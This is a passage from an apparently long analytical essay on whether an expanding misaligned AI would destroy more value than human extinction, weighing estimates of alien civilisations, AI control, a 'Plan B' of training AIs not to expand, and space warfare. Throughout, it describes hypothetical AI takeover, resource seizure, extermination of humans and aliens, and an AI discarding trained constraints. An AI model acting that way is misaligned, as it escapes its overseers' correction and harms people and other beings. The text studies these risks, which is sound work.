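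Cook couldn't reproduce Hanson's result, and thinks that Hanson and his colleagues changed reference classes halfway through their argument. They estimated the number of hard steps by comparing humans with observers on planets that stay habitable for about as long as the Earth, which favours three to eight steps. They then compared humans with all civilisations, including those around long-lived stars, to show that humans are early. If they had used the wider group throughout, the simplest conclusion would have been that planets around long-lived stars rarely produce civilisations. Humans would then be fairly typical, and we wouldn't need a deadline to explain when they appeared.

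This criticism is weaker if such planets are habitable. When Cook gave a wide range of values equal weight and assumed that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the probability that we are alone under SSA fell to 59 per cent. It fell to 40 per cent when he assumed only that no aliens had reached the Earth, and not that we would be able to see them from a distance. Better evidence about red dwarf planets could therefore change the SSA estimates considerably, but would make little difference to anyone who accepts SIA.

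### Riché's 84 per cent

These figures from Cook's table are probabilities of other civilisations being present, whereas *s* is a share of space. In 2025 Maxime Riché used Cook's and Finnveden's results to estimate *s* directly. He estimated that other civilisations would recover about 84 per cent of the resources that an Earth-based civilisation would have used on Cook's model, and 64 per cent on Finnveden's, which he regards as the conservative figure. He got the 84 per cent by measuring areas on one of Cook's published graphs, so its second digit is unreliable. He also suggested that stars burning out before others arrived might reduce the 84 per cent to about 79.

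Both figures assume total utilitarianism and a version of evidential decision theory in which people count only their exact copies. The calculation weights each possible universe by the number of copies of us in it and by how much space their descendants would get. Riché puts the share at at most 50 per cent on Cook's starting assumptions, and at most 1 per cent on Finnveden's, for someone who considers only what their own actions cause and doesn't treat our existence as evidence that life is common. He thinks such a person can mostly ignore aliens. The two limits differ because Cook and Finnveden made different guesses about life before any anthropic reasoning, and those guesses hardly matter once SIA or evidential decision theory is applied.

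The table sets out which estimates depend on which assumptions.

| Estimate | Relies on | Needs evidential decision theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and colleagues, 39 to 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe | Wide uncertainty about how life begins; our existence isn't evidence | No |
| Hanson and colleagues, grabby aliens are coming | SSA, several hard steps, long-lived habitable planets | No |
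| Olson and Ord, expanding civilisations are probably common | SIA | No |
| Finnveden, 64 to 70 per cent of our share inherited | Travel between galaxies, and either SIA or total utilitarianism with the right decision theory | Only for those who reject SIA |
| Riché, 84 per cent of our share inherited | Cook's model, total utilitarianism, exact copies | Yes, or SIA as a substitute |

People who accept SIA as a rule for forming beliefs don't need to take a position on decision theory. When Riché weighted universes by the number of copies alone, which amounts to using SIA, the recovered share on Cook's model was about 90 per cent. This is higher than 84 per cent because the method gives less weight to emptier universes, where humans would have had more space to themselves.

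Someone who rejects SIA but accepts evidential decision theory could think it 85 per cent likely that no grabby civilisation will ever come near us, and still choose policies as if others would inherit most of our space. When she judges how bad human extinction would be for the universe around us, she relies on the 85 per cent estimate. When she decides whether to fund pandemic prevention, she considers the effects of the same decision everywhere her copies are making it. Using a low *s* for the first question and a high *s* for the second therefore need not be a mistake.

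Critics can also object to the large role of exact copies. The approach works only if the universe is big enough to contain them, which is plausible but unproven, and the copies can never affect one another. Someone who finds it strange that creatures beyond any possible contact should influence a health budget has a reason to prefer causal decision theory. A defender can reply that a total utilitarian cares about welfare wherever it is, and that it is also strange to ignore the evidence a choice provides about distant welfare.

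### Combining the two kinds of heir

These models include civilisations from other planets but not a later species from Earth, which Riché mentions as a reason to think his estimate too low. The two can be combined with a rough formula. Let *A* be the share that aliens would take and *p* the chance that another species on Earth builds a space-faring civilisation. If that takes about 500 million years, the new species could reach about 90 per cent of the space that aliens would have left empty. Then

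*s* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *p* × 0.9

The first row of the table uses an alien share of 0.1, a guess at what someone who thinks humans are probably alone would conclude. The other two rows use the figures from Finnveden and Riché.

| Share taken by aliens (*A*) | *p* = 0 | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

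If aliens are common, a new intelligent species on Earth would make little difference, since others would have taken most of the space anyway. If aliens are rare, *s* could still be about a half, because the reason they are rare may not apply to Earth. Most of the uncertainty in Sandberg and colleagues' estimate concerns how life begins, and life has already begun here. An empty galaxy is therefore compatible with a good chance that intelligence would evolve again on Earth, especially if Mills and colleagues are right that humans are less exceptional than they appear.

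For people who think we are probably alone, *s* depends mostly on how humans die out. An engineered virus that killed only people would leave apes, crows and octopuses with up to 1.9 billion years to produce a successor. A disaster that killed most animals would leave the same amount of time, but much more evolution would be needed to produce one.

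## The argument that an expanding AI destroys more value than extinction

If other civilisations would eventually settle much of the space that humans might have used, an AI that settled it first would take it from them as well as from humanity. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave it for them. Someone can therefore think that a universe of paperclips is no worse than an empty one and still regard AI takeover as much worse than extinction. The argument has four premises:

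- the AI that takes over spreads beyond the solar system;
- it holds what it settles, so nobody else can use that space;
- if humans had died out without successors, others would have used a good part of it;
- the others would have done something better with it than the AI does.

### How the argument developed

People have mostly made this argument in forum posts and comments. In a one-sentence comment on Christiano's 2018 essay on good successors, a reader wrote that if valuable alien life could exist within our reach, a worthless AI that expanded would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone. The reader did not estimate how much worse.

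Evira, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, made the case with an example. Suppose one advanced civilisation arises for every 100 galaxies, and each can reach its own 100 and those of its neighbours. If a rogue AI takes over here, it turns our 100 galaxies into something like paperclips and keeps other civilisations out. If an engineered disease kills everyone instead, a neighbouring civilisation can settle those galaxies and may do something we would value. Evira concluded that people should put more effort into preventing catastrophes that would keep other civilisations out.

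One commenter used Finnveden's rounded figure of 70 per cent for the share that others would inherit. If a misaligned AI's universe is worth no more than an empty one, and aliens are worth as much as humans, then preventing the takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction. The commenter pointed out that the territory that aliens would have taken before probes from Earth arrived doesn't affect the comparison, because it reduces what is at stake in both catastrophes by the same proportion.

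Maxime Riché developed the argument in a series of posts in 2025. The introduction, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, collects earlier remarks, including a 2023 exchange between William MacAskill and Toby Ord. MacAskill suggested that someone could reasonably give a 90 per cent chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth after us, and a 90 per cent chance that aliens would settle the solar systems we would have settled. If the two chances are independent, there is only a 1 per cent chance that those systems stay empty. If these other civilisations would also be about as valuable as ours, extinction would lose about 1 per cent of the value of the future, while a worthless AI that expanded would lose all of it. Ord replied that he thought it more likely that we are alone in the region we can affect, but he accepted that the alternative was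 plausible enough to analyse.

### Comparing the losses

The quantities *s*, *a* and *m* are enough to state the argument exactly. Set the value of a good human-led future at 1. If humans die out, others settle a fraction *s* of the space and create *a* per unit of resources, so the space ends up worth *s* × *a*. If a misaligned AI takes over and settles everything that humans would have settled, the space is worth *m*. The losses are

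extinction: 1 − *s* × *a*

expansionist takeover: 1 − *m*

Takeover is worse exactly when *m* is less than *s* × *a*. The formula covers only what happens in space, and it assumes that value grows in proportion to resources.

In the commenter's case, *s* is 0.7, *a* is 1 and *m* is 0. Extinction loses 0.3 and takeover loses 1, so takeover is about 3.3 times as bad. The next table changes the assumptions one or two at a time. The 0.25 figure for *m* is in line with Christiano's guess about how much value unaligned AIs would recover.

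| Situation | *s* | *a* | *m* | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others do as well as humans, and the AI creates nothing | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Others do as well as humans, and the AI creates something | 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Others do as well as humans but rarely come | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Others usually come but achieve little | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
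| Others usually come and do slightly more harm than good | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

Extinction is worse in the last three rows. When *a* is positive, takeover is worse exactly when *s* exceeds *m*/*a*. If others do four times as well as the AI with the same resources, they need to inherit more than a quarter of the space for takeover to be worse. If they do no better than the AI, extinction is worse unless they inherit all of it.

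If we are probably alone and a universe controlled by the AI would be worthless, the two losses are nearly equal. With *s* at 0.1, *a* at 0.5 and *m* at 0, extinction loses 0.95 and takeover loses 1. Takeover is still worse, but the difference is so small that hardly anyone would change their plans because of it.

The ratio of the losses also depends on the baseline. A human-led future might turn out worse than a good one, so its expected value might be only 0.8. Against that baseline, the first row of the table gives a loss of 0.1 from extinction and 0.8 from takeover, so takeover looks eight times as bad as extinction instead of 3.3 times. The difference between the two losses is 0.7 with either baseline, so the claim that takeover is worse is much more stable than the claim that it is three times as bad.

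The formula requires the expected value of *s* × *a*, which may differ from the product of their averages because *s* and *a* may be related. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that evolution readily produces civilisations like ours, with *s* at 0.9 and *a* at 0.8, and a 50 per cent chance that it rarely does, with *s* at 0.1 and *a* at 0.2. The expected product is 0.37, but the product of the averages is 0.25. *s* and *a* could also be inversely related. If only a very narrow evolutionary path leads to a space-faring civilisation, such civilisations would be rare but much like us, so *s* would be low where *a* was high.

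### Would the AI expand?

Evira doubted that a rogue AI would leave any room for aliens, since an agent able to take over the world by itself could probably settle other galaxies too and would have an interest in keeping the resources. Some years earlier, Steve Omohundro had argued more generally that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, so a capable AI has a motive to acquire them whatever its ultimate goal.

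A commenter with experience of existential risk research agreed that a single superintelligence would behave this way but thought that an AI catastrophe might look quite different. Christiano, for example, has described a gradual loss of control in which no single AI plans to seize the world. The commenter thought Omohundro's argument justified significant confidence that an AI would gather resources, but not more than 90 per cent, because nobody has yet built the technology that would cause the catastrophe.

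Riché gives more specific reasons to expect that some AIs would destroy humanity without going on to expand. Killing everyone is easier than killing everyone and then surviving, and intellectual work, which is enough to design a weapon, will probably be automated before the manual work an AI would need to maintain itself. AIs might also fight one another too fast for any of them to think properly. And developers may train AIs not to care much about their own survival or about long-term effects. The RAND team's conclusion that an AI would need to be able to operate without humans to cause extinction is evidence against this, since an AI that depended on people would fail before it killed the last of them. An AI that kills everyone and then breaks down has not gained permanent control over the future, so for this comparison it has caused something very close to extinction without successors.

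The possibility that the AI never expands makes the gap between the catastrophes smaller without reversing it. Let *q* be the chance that an AI that has taken over goes on to expand. If it stays at home, others can settle the rest of space just as they would after extinction, so takeover leaves an expected value of

*q* × *m* + (1 − *q*) × *s* × *a*

Subtracting the *s* × *a* that extinction leaves gives *q* × (*m* − *s* × *a*). The sign depends only on the part in brackets. When *s* is 0.7, *a* is 1 and *m* is 0, a 60 per cent chance of expansion reduces the loss from takeover from 1 to 0.72, which is 2.4 times the loss from extinction. With a 10 per cent chance, the loss from takeover is 0.37, only 1.2 times the loss from extinction.

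This result assumes that an AI that stays on Earth leaves others as free to expand as extinction would. It probably wouldn't, because an AI that ruled the planet permanently could prevent another intelligent species from evolving here. If aliens are rare, most of *s* may come from the chance of such a species. Suppose that aliens would take 10 per cent of the space, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of a new species on Earth, which would start late and so reach only about 90 per cent of what aliens left. After extinction, *s* is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.51. After a takeover by an AI that stayed on Earth and allowed no rivals, it would be 0.1. Even an AI that never expanded would then be considerably worse than extinction for the rest of the universe, provided the new species would have done something worthwhile.

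The value of *m* also has to describe the AIs that expand, which may differ from the rest. An AI whose goals a single planet could satisfy is less likely to expand and more likely to leave people alone. Most AIs that settle galaxies will be those that always want more of something. Riché makes a similar point about early, weak AIs, whose goals may be less sensitive to scale than those of the more capable AIs that follow.

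### Would it keep others out?

The commenter who calculated the three-to-one ratio added that it holds only if civilisations keep the territory they reach first. If a stronger civilisation could take space from an AI, some of the loss would be temporary, although the same civilisation could also take space from humans.

Nate Soares has given a reason to think that borders would hold. By the time two civilisations from different galaxies met, both would have reached the limits of technology, and he doubts that either could destroy a rival spread across many galaxies without using a lot of resources. He expects them to trade instead. He was writing about humans with an aligned AI, but a misaligned AI would have the same technology and just as much reason to avoid war.

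Trade would let others get some value from the AI's territory. An alien civilisation might, for instance, make paperclips for the AI in exchange for its keeping a few conscious beings alive. But the aliens would have to use their own resources for this, so they would recover much less value than if they had owned the territory. The person whose guesses about human and AI control implied an *m* of about 0.17 before trade also guessed that perhaps half the total value of AI control would come from acausal trade, which needs no contact. That would put *m* at about a third. He still thought that a misaligned AI was probably somewhat worse than no space-faring civilisation from Earth, because of the aliens, which on these figures means that he puts *s* × *a* above a third.

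### Would anyone have come?

Estimates of *s* range from below 0.1 to above 0.8, depending mainly on what people infer from their own existence. Soares reached a high figure in a different way, by considering what would happen if humanity never built superintelligence. He guessed a 50 per cent chance that an alien species would eventually overrun us, a 30 per cent chance that an AI built by aliens would, and a 20 per cent chance that we would keep control of our region. He called these numbers rough and unstable. They imply about an 80 per cent chance that aliens or their AI would reach our region even if humans still occupied it.

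He didn't conclude that extinction would be acceptable. He thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away, so what happens here determines how a sphere of stars about 250 million light-years in radius is used. Even if aliens elsewhere are friendly, that region could be filled with something good or with paperclips.

This is a strong reason to care whether a human-led civilisation or a misaligned AI gets the sphere, because either would arrive first. It is a weaker reason to think that extinction would leave the sphere unused. Probes travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light would cross 250 million light-years in a little over 300 million years, while a star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion. Expanding aliens who had already reached the edge of the sphere could therefore still use most of its starlight. They would lose more if they hadn't set out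 yet, but on Soares's estimates the space would probably not stay empty for good. On his view, extinction is a disaster because he expects the newcomers to do much worse with the stars than people would.

### Would aliens do something worthwhile?

Evira argued that human values such as fun and learning exist because they helped our ancestors survive, so evolution might give aliens similar ones. Brian Tomasik, whom *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes at length, was less hopeful. He pointed out that humans value compassion highly and a randomly chosen species would probably value something else more. Bonobos might have built a kinder civilisation than ours, but chimpanzees or killer whales might have built a much crueller one. When a colleague suggested that only cooperative species could settle space, Tomasik answered that a species could also prevent infighting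 through authoritarian rule or loyalty limited to its own group.

Anthony DiGiovanni, another writer in the same collection, noted that humanity's record is not obviously better than average. People have gradually extended moral concern from their tribes to other humans and, to some degree, to animals. They have also built factory farms and committed genocide, and they are unusually prone to planned violence for primates. He thinks any argument on the question must be speculative, because we know of only one species that might settle space.

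Soares has made the most detailed guesses. He thinks a future run by a randomly chosen alien species would be much better than an empty universe, and that aliens whose rule would be worse than an empty universe are fairly rare. But he suspects that an alien-run future would be worth orders of magnitude less than one run by humans, even unenhanced ones. Much of his pessimism comes from doubts about whether aliens would be conscious. He puts the odds that many, rather than few, advanced alien species are conscious at about one to two or one to three, and sees perhaps a one in four chance that his picture contains a huge mistake. He thinks the most common kind of alien would have no experiences, but would have an interesting history and culture, and that humans would, on reflection, be glad to have it as a neighbour.

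To illustrate how a mind could be powerful without being conscious, he imagines a machine that repeatedly takes random actions and resets time until its actions happen to produce a chosen result. If the result were a galaxy of paperclips, the machine would appear to plan, defend itself and overcome obstacles without thinking at all. Nobody can build such a machine. The example shows only that steering the world towards a goal doesn't logically require experience. It doesn't settle whether evolution could produce a technological species without experience.

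Some of the newcomers would be misaligned AIs. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves by building one. He estimates that a humanity without superintelligence would have an 80% chance of being overrun, including a 30% chance of being overrun by alien-built AIs, which is a little over a third of the total. So *a* has to average over both evolved aliens and AIs, though people who use the displacement argument often picture living aliens replacing us. If evolved aliens were worth 0.6 and AIs from elsewhere were worth nothing, *a* would be about 0.4.

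Combining several of these doubts makes *a* quite small. Suppose five in eight of the newcomers are evolved species, 30 per cent of those are conscious, the conscious ones produce half the value of a good human-led future, and the rest of the newcomers produce none. Then *a* is about 0.09. With *s* at 0.8, extinction loses about 0.93 and a worthless AI that expands loses 1. Takeover is still worse, but by 8 per cent instead of a factor of three. The gap is larger if unconscious aliens with rich cultures are worth something, as Soares finds plausible.

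The ranking also depends on how much worse than aliens a misaligned AI would be. Soares expects a large drop in value from aliens to AI as well, because an evolved species would have acquired its goals in a way more like ours. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, makes the same judgment from a standpoint meant to include strange alien civilisations, and calls the likely results of superintelligence "horrifying from a cosmopolitan perspective". Soares argues that a cosmopolitan can prefer one kind of stranger to another, because being open to very different minds doesn't require indifference about what they do. An open-minded person can prefer that the galaxy go to a friendly and varied alien civilisation rather than a paperclip factory, even though both are foreign to us.

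If any sufficiently advanced mind is conscious, as Barnett thinks likely, then *a* and *m* both go up. If consciousness depends on accidents of evolution, both go down, though perhaps not by the same amount, since an alien brain is probably more like ours than a data centre is. Learning more about consciousness could therefore change the size of the gap a great deal without changing the ranking.

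One commenter on Evira's post suggested that the argument could hold even if aliens valued nothing that we value. According to an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds, agents in distant places who reason alike have grounds to respect one another's values, because each one's choice is evidence about what the others choose. If we take care not to let an AI seize space from aliens with foreign values, that is evidence that civilisations elsewhere are taking the same care, including some whose AIs would otherwise seize space from aliens who share our values. This replaces the premise that aliens would use the space well with a much more controversial premise about decision theory.

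### Riché's claim that civilisations are similar

Riché is far more optimistic than Soares about the value aliens would create. His speculative best guess is that other space-faring civilisations would create 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit of resources as ours would. His 50 per cent confidence interval runs from 90 to 105 per cent, and his 80 per cent interval from 25 to 200 per cent.

He gives two arguments. First, we know so little about the far future that learning whether a civilisation descends from humans or from aliens should hardly change our estimate of its value. Second, any species that settles space must have passed through the same demanding selection, which may leave little room for differences between them. He grants that the claim would fail if only one's own exact values counted and people could reliably pass those values on to their successors.

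The claim compares aliens with humanity's *expected* future, which includes the futures in which humans fail, so it doesn't imply that aliens would match a good human-led future. If humans have an even chance of a good future and otherwise achieve nothing, an alien civilisation with the same prospects is worth only 0.5 on the scale used for *a*. Pessimists can accept Riché's claim easily, because they think humanity's expected future is worth little. Soares thinks that humanity will probably fail to align its AI while most alien species succeed, so he could think that an average alien civilisation has better prospects than ours. However, he expects a successful alien civilisation to be worth much less than a successful human one.

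A participant in a 2025 online symposium on the Effective Altruism Forum found it plausible that other agents, if any are within reach, would take most of the space, but he found the similarity claim implausible. He said that he had some influence over what humans do and none over what aliens do, and he thought that the best futures were worth far more than middling ones. Riché answered that the claim was about the average value of different civilisations, not about who could influence them. The participant said that he had understood this, and that the future could still go in many ways, which people could steer only on the human side.

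The two of them were partly answering different questions. Influence over human affairs is an excellent reason to prevent both catastrophes, but it can't help rank them, because either one ends that influence. The participant's other point, that the best futures are worth far more than middling ones, does affect the ranking. If only a few very specific uses of a galaxy are worth much, aliens would rarely choose them, *a* would be close to 0, and the argument that takeover is worse would be much weaker.

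Another participant asked what Riché thought of building a misaligned AI and letting it loose, since that seemed fairly similar to letting other civilisations take over. This points to a weakness in the argument from uncertainty. If we know too little about the far future to reasonably distinguish between human and alien descendants, we might also know too little to distinguish either from an AI. Then *m* would be about equal to *a*, and since *s* is less than 1, extinction would be worse than takeover. To keep his conclusion, Riché has to hold that we know much more about the value of misaligned AIs than about the value of aliens. His argument from selection supports this, because aliens, unlike an AI, have been through something like our evolution, although Barnett would reply that only the AI has learned from our writing.

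### Riché's model

Riché combined these ideas in a model of which risks are worth reducing. The model has three possible outcomes: an aligned civilisation from Earth settles space and creates a value of 1, a misaligned AI settles space and creates no value, or nothing from Earth settles space and other civilisations use part of it.

Riché values the last outcome using the ratio of the universe's value if no civilisation from Earth expands to its value if one does. He multiplies 84 per cent, the share of resources that other civilisations would recover, by a deliberately cautious 90 per cent for similarity, and rounds the result down from 75.6 to 75 per cent. He calls the idea that this ratio is close to 1 the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis.

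In his optimistic scenario, humans have a 50 per cent chance of aligning AI. An aligned AI always expands, and a misaligned one expands half the time, so the chance that something from Earth expands is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Two thirds of those cases involve an aligned AI (0.5 / 0.75), so a civilisation from Earth that expands is worth 0.67 on average. The universe without one is worth 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.5. Multiplying the ratio by the 50 per cent chance of alignment would be a mistake, because misaligned AIs that never leave Earth don't lower the average for civilisations that expand.

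On the scale used earlier, this puts *s* × *a* at about 0.5 and *m* at 0, so extinction would lose about half the value of a good human-led future, and an expansionist takeover would lose all of it.

Riché's formulas then give the gain from moving probability between outcomes. The table shows the gain from moving 100 percentage points, so moving one point gains a hundredth as much.

| What becomes more likely | If nobody else would use the space | If the ratio is 0.75 |
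|---|---|---|
| Something from Earth expands, with the same odds of being aligned | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| A misaligned AI stays at home instead of expanding | 0 | 0.50 |
| An aligned AI expands instead of a misaligned one | 1 | 1 |
| Equal effort on the first row and the third | 0.83 | 0.58 |

The first row represents work on nuclear war and pandemics, which Riché says loses three quarters of its value. The second represents work on the case in which alignment fails, which he calls "Plan B". This work goes from worthless to nearly as valuable as the work in the last row, which represents his picture of what the AI safety community does now.

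He then adjusts for how hard each probability is to change. He assumes that probabilities near 50 per cent are the easiest to shift, so he multiplies each gain by *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability being changed. His post writes the factor for expansion as *S* × (*S* − 1), which must be a slip because it would make every gain negative. With the signs corrected, work on keeping a misaligned AI at home gains 0.094 and work on alignment gains 0.25, so the first is 37.5 per cent as valuable as the second.

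That figure uses the 75 per cent chance that anything from Earth expands. Plan B targets only the 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI expands, which matters in the half of cases where AI is misaligned. Applying the adjustment to that chance gives a gain of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a quarter of the gain from alignment. Plan B still looks worth some effort, but somewhat less than on Riché's version.

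Riché's model also values other civilisations at about the human average. In his pessimistic scenario, humans have only a 1 per cent chance of aligning AI, so the universe without us is worth only about 0.015, and a misaligned AI that fills it destroys very little. Someone who agrees with Soares that most aliens handle the problem better than we do would reject this assumption. If the universe without us were worth 0.5 despite humanity's poor chances, Riché's adjusted formulas would make effort spent keeping a misaligned AI at home about 12 times as valuable as the same effort spent on alignment. The case for Plan B is therefore strongest for people who think that humans will probably fail to align AI but that most other civilisations will do well.

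### Keeping a failed AI at home

Before his series, Riché asked readers of an online forum what would follow if aliens were common and as good as humans. One replied that the main lesson was to build fail-safes into AI so that it wouldn't spread if alignment failed. Riché proposes training early AIs to actively want *not* to settle space. If developers later made AI accept correction, they could remove this desire and let the aligned AI expand.

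The obvious difficulty, which Riché acknowledges by quoting Finnveden, is that a takeover would be evidence that training had failed. He answers that as long as developers have some power to shape an AI's goals, changing how a misaligned AI behaves shouldn't be extremely hard. A dislike of space travel might be easier to instil than good values in general, because it is simpler to describe and an AI that never gets the chance to leave Earth during training has little reason to lose it. But nobody could test this dislike in realistic conditions before the takeover, and an AI that wanted more resources for some other reason would have a strong motive to get rid of it.

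Riché also speculates that the same reasoning could count against some existing safety work. AI control, which aims to prevent harm from AIs that may already be misaligned, mostly protects people from early, fairly weak systems, the ones most likely to destroy humanity without being able to spread. If control prevents such a disaster and a more capable misaligned AI takes over later, other civilizations lose space that they would have had. He thinks this is fairly unlikely to make the work harmful overall, and it would not reduce the value of saving the people alive at the time.

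For those people, keeping the AI on Earth could have a serious drawback. Christiano's argument that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity relied on the vast resources it could find elsewhere. An AI that used the whole solar system could still leave the Earth its sunlight, which is about one two-billionth of the Sun's output. If its dislike of expansion kept it on Earth, people would take up a large share of the resources available to it, and a slight concern for them would be much less likely to save them.

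## Harm to extraterrestrial civilisations themselves

An AI that spreads beyond the solar system could harm aliens in two ways. It could occupy empty space that they would have settled later, which is the loss at issue in the displacement argument. It could also reach places where they already live, and kill them or take control of their world. Human extinction without successors would do neither, because no one would be left to expand into space.

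Only a species that would have expanded can lose empty space to an AI. A species that never leaves home adds nothing to the inherited share, *s*, but an AI could still destroy it. If most civilisations stay at home, as the self-indication assumption gives some reason to think, *s* could be low even if there are many possible victims. Rejecting the displacement argument because nobody else would have settled the empty space therefore doesn't rule out harm to civilisations in the AI's path.

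### Planets with simple life

For most of its history the Earth had no animals, and many living planets may have nothing more complex than microbes. An indifferent AI would treat such a planet much like a dead one, as matter near a source of energy. The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick* describes a scenario by the novelist Charles Stross in which the destruction is deliberate. Self-copying probes break up the planets of each system they reach and build solar-powered computers from them. The computers then search nearby stars for signs of life, such as oxygen, in order to wipe it out. An AI that only wanted material would also destroy this life, without searching for it, if it eventually used every planet.

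Microbes almost certainly can't suffer, so destroying them harms no moral patient alive at the time, but it prevents whatever might have evolved from them. If one living planet in a million would have gone on to produce a civilisation, an AI that used up a million such planets would prevent one civilisation on average. People who value life for its own sake would count all million planets as losses. If a planet has animals, the judgment depends on whether wild animals' lives are good on balance, as it does on Earth.

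### Civilisations that cannot leave their planet

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares count alien life among the likely victims of a superintelligence that people build. They expect it to spread to other stars, where it could destroy living worlds before civilisations had a chance to develop. In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, Soares expects the damage to stop at "the boundaries defended by distant alien superintelligences". Aliens without such defences would be inside the AI's territory.

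They might not see it coming. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, explains a point of Robin Hanson's about civilisations that are serious about spreading. They would push their technology to its physical limits, so each would look from outside like a sphere growing at nearly the speed of light. Light from the start of the expansion would arrive only a little before the sphere itself. If the expansion begins at a distance *d* in light-years and moves at a speed *v*, the longest possible warning in years is

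*d* × (*c*/*v* − 1)

where *c* is the speed of light.

| Speed of expansion | Starting 2.5 million light-years away | Starting 100 million light-years away |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent of light speed | 625,000 years | 25 million years |
| 99 per cent | 25,000 years | 1 million years |
| 99.99 per cent | 250 years | 10,000 years |

A species as advanced as humans were in 1800 would notice nothing in any of these cases until very late. A species with good telescopes might have thousands of years to prepare, which could be enough to change the outcome.

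The AI would have the same reasons to kill these aliens as to kill people, and sparing them would again take a tiny share of its resources. But one of the main reasons to hope that it would spare humans is that it learned from human writing, and this doesn't apply to aliens. If it cares about something like humans in particular, it could keep people alive on Earth and destroy every other civilisation it met. If it is more generally reluctant to kill whoever is already there, aliens would benefit too.

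*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé 2023) describes another motive, based on the "dark forest" hypothesis from a novel by Liu Cixin, in which every civilisation hides because any other might destroy it. In the simplest game-theoretic version, a civilisation that discovers another can strike or do nothing. Striking destroys the other civilisation and has a small positive payoff for the discoverer, because it removes a possible future enemy. Doing nothing has a payoff of zero at best and leaves the discoverer open to attack. Striking is therefore always better, and the weaker side is safe only if it stays silent.

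The conclusion depends on assuming that the attacker loses nothing by attacking, that nobody else can see the attack, and that the two sides can't gain anything from each other. These assumptions are open to question. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, the writer Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that even far superior aliens would be unlikely to attack, partly because neighbouring civilisations might notice the aggression and join in. That risk could restrain a civilisation that is trying to stay hidden, but it is a weaker restraint on an AI that is already expanding in plain sight and can destroy a planet with hardly any effort.

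If the AI let aliens live, it would have no more use for their labour than for ours, so the most likely form of subjugation is confinement. They would keep their planet and its sunlight, while the AI would own everything around them. Their position would be much like that of human survivors of a takeover.

### Meeting an advanced civilisation at a border

A civilisation that has spread through its own galaxy is much harder to attack. How it fares against an AI depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space and whether the two sides can trade.

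In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge (2025) examines three weapons in a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy uses most of its stars' energy and has technology as good as physics allows.

- **Lasers** would arrive without warning, since nothing travels faster than light. He thinks a galaxy could focus about 10<sup>35</sup> watts on one spot, enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second (he writes ten microseconds, which doesn't match his own figures). But the attacker would be aiming at where its target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that change course at random.
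- **Projectiles** at 90 per cent of light speed could correct their aim as they approached. They would also give the defenders up to about 280,000 years of warning. The defenders wouldn't have to destroy them, only blind their sensors and push them slightly off course, because space is so empty that they would then almost certainly hit nothing.
- **Invasion ships** would have to slow down, and their exhaust would point at the people they were trying to surprise, probably for thousands of years. They would then have to fight an entrenched enemy with its industry close at hand.

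Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources in the war than it could gain by taking the other galaxy. He makes exceptions for attackers who want to destroy the other side for its own sake, and for attacks on young, inexperienced civilisations that have only recently gained control of a galaxy, which a first strike could destroy with far fewer resources.

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds several errors in this argument but suggests that its conclusion probably holds. The largest error concerns the lasers. Light spreads out as it travels, so a tight beam needs a very wide source, and the critique claims that Millidge's mirrors are too small by a factor of ten billion. That factor looks exaggerated, but the standard formula still gives a source about 10<sup>11</sup> metres wide for infrared light and a spot 300 kilometres in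 radius, which is tens of thousands of times wider than his mirrors. The critique also estimates that deflecting a billion-kilogram projectile would take about 10<sup>20</sup> joules. This is a lot of energy, but the projectile would carry about 10<sup>26</sup> joules at 90 per cent of light speed, so the defender would still use only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker, and defence keeps its advantage after both corrections.

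The critique's more serious objection is that Millidge assumes two equal sides, which comes close to assuming the answer. An AI that already held millions of galaxies might overwhelm a civilisation that held one. The essayist Gwern disagrees with Millidge in *Colder Wars*, arguing that deterrence will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are therefore almost certain. His opening example is the novel *Ender's Game*, in which humans destroy an alien species for fear of another invasion. The danger of a pre-emptive strike is greatest when a species lives on a few planets with predictable positions.

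If defence has the advantage, the AI and its neighbours would probably keep what they reached first. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, points out that even a paperclip maximiser would end up with fewer paperclips if it spent its resources on invasion. Soares expects mature civilisations to trade, and imagines alien ants who would gladly kill their human trading partners but can't, because the humans are too well defended. An AI could likewise trade honestly with strong neighbours and exterminate weak ones, so peace at its borders would not be evidence of goodwill towards anyone inside them.

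If attackers have the advantage, both sides have reason to strike early. The AI might then conquer civilisations that would otherwise have been safe, which would make the harm much greater than Millidge's analysis suggests. But it might also lose, and then some of the damage would be temporary.

### Would people do the same?

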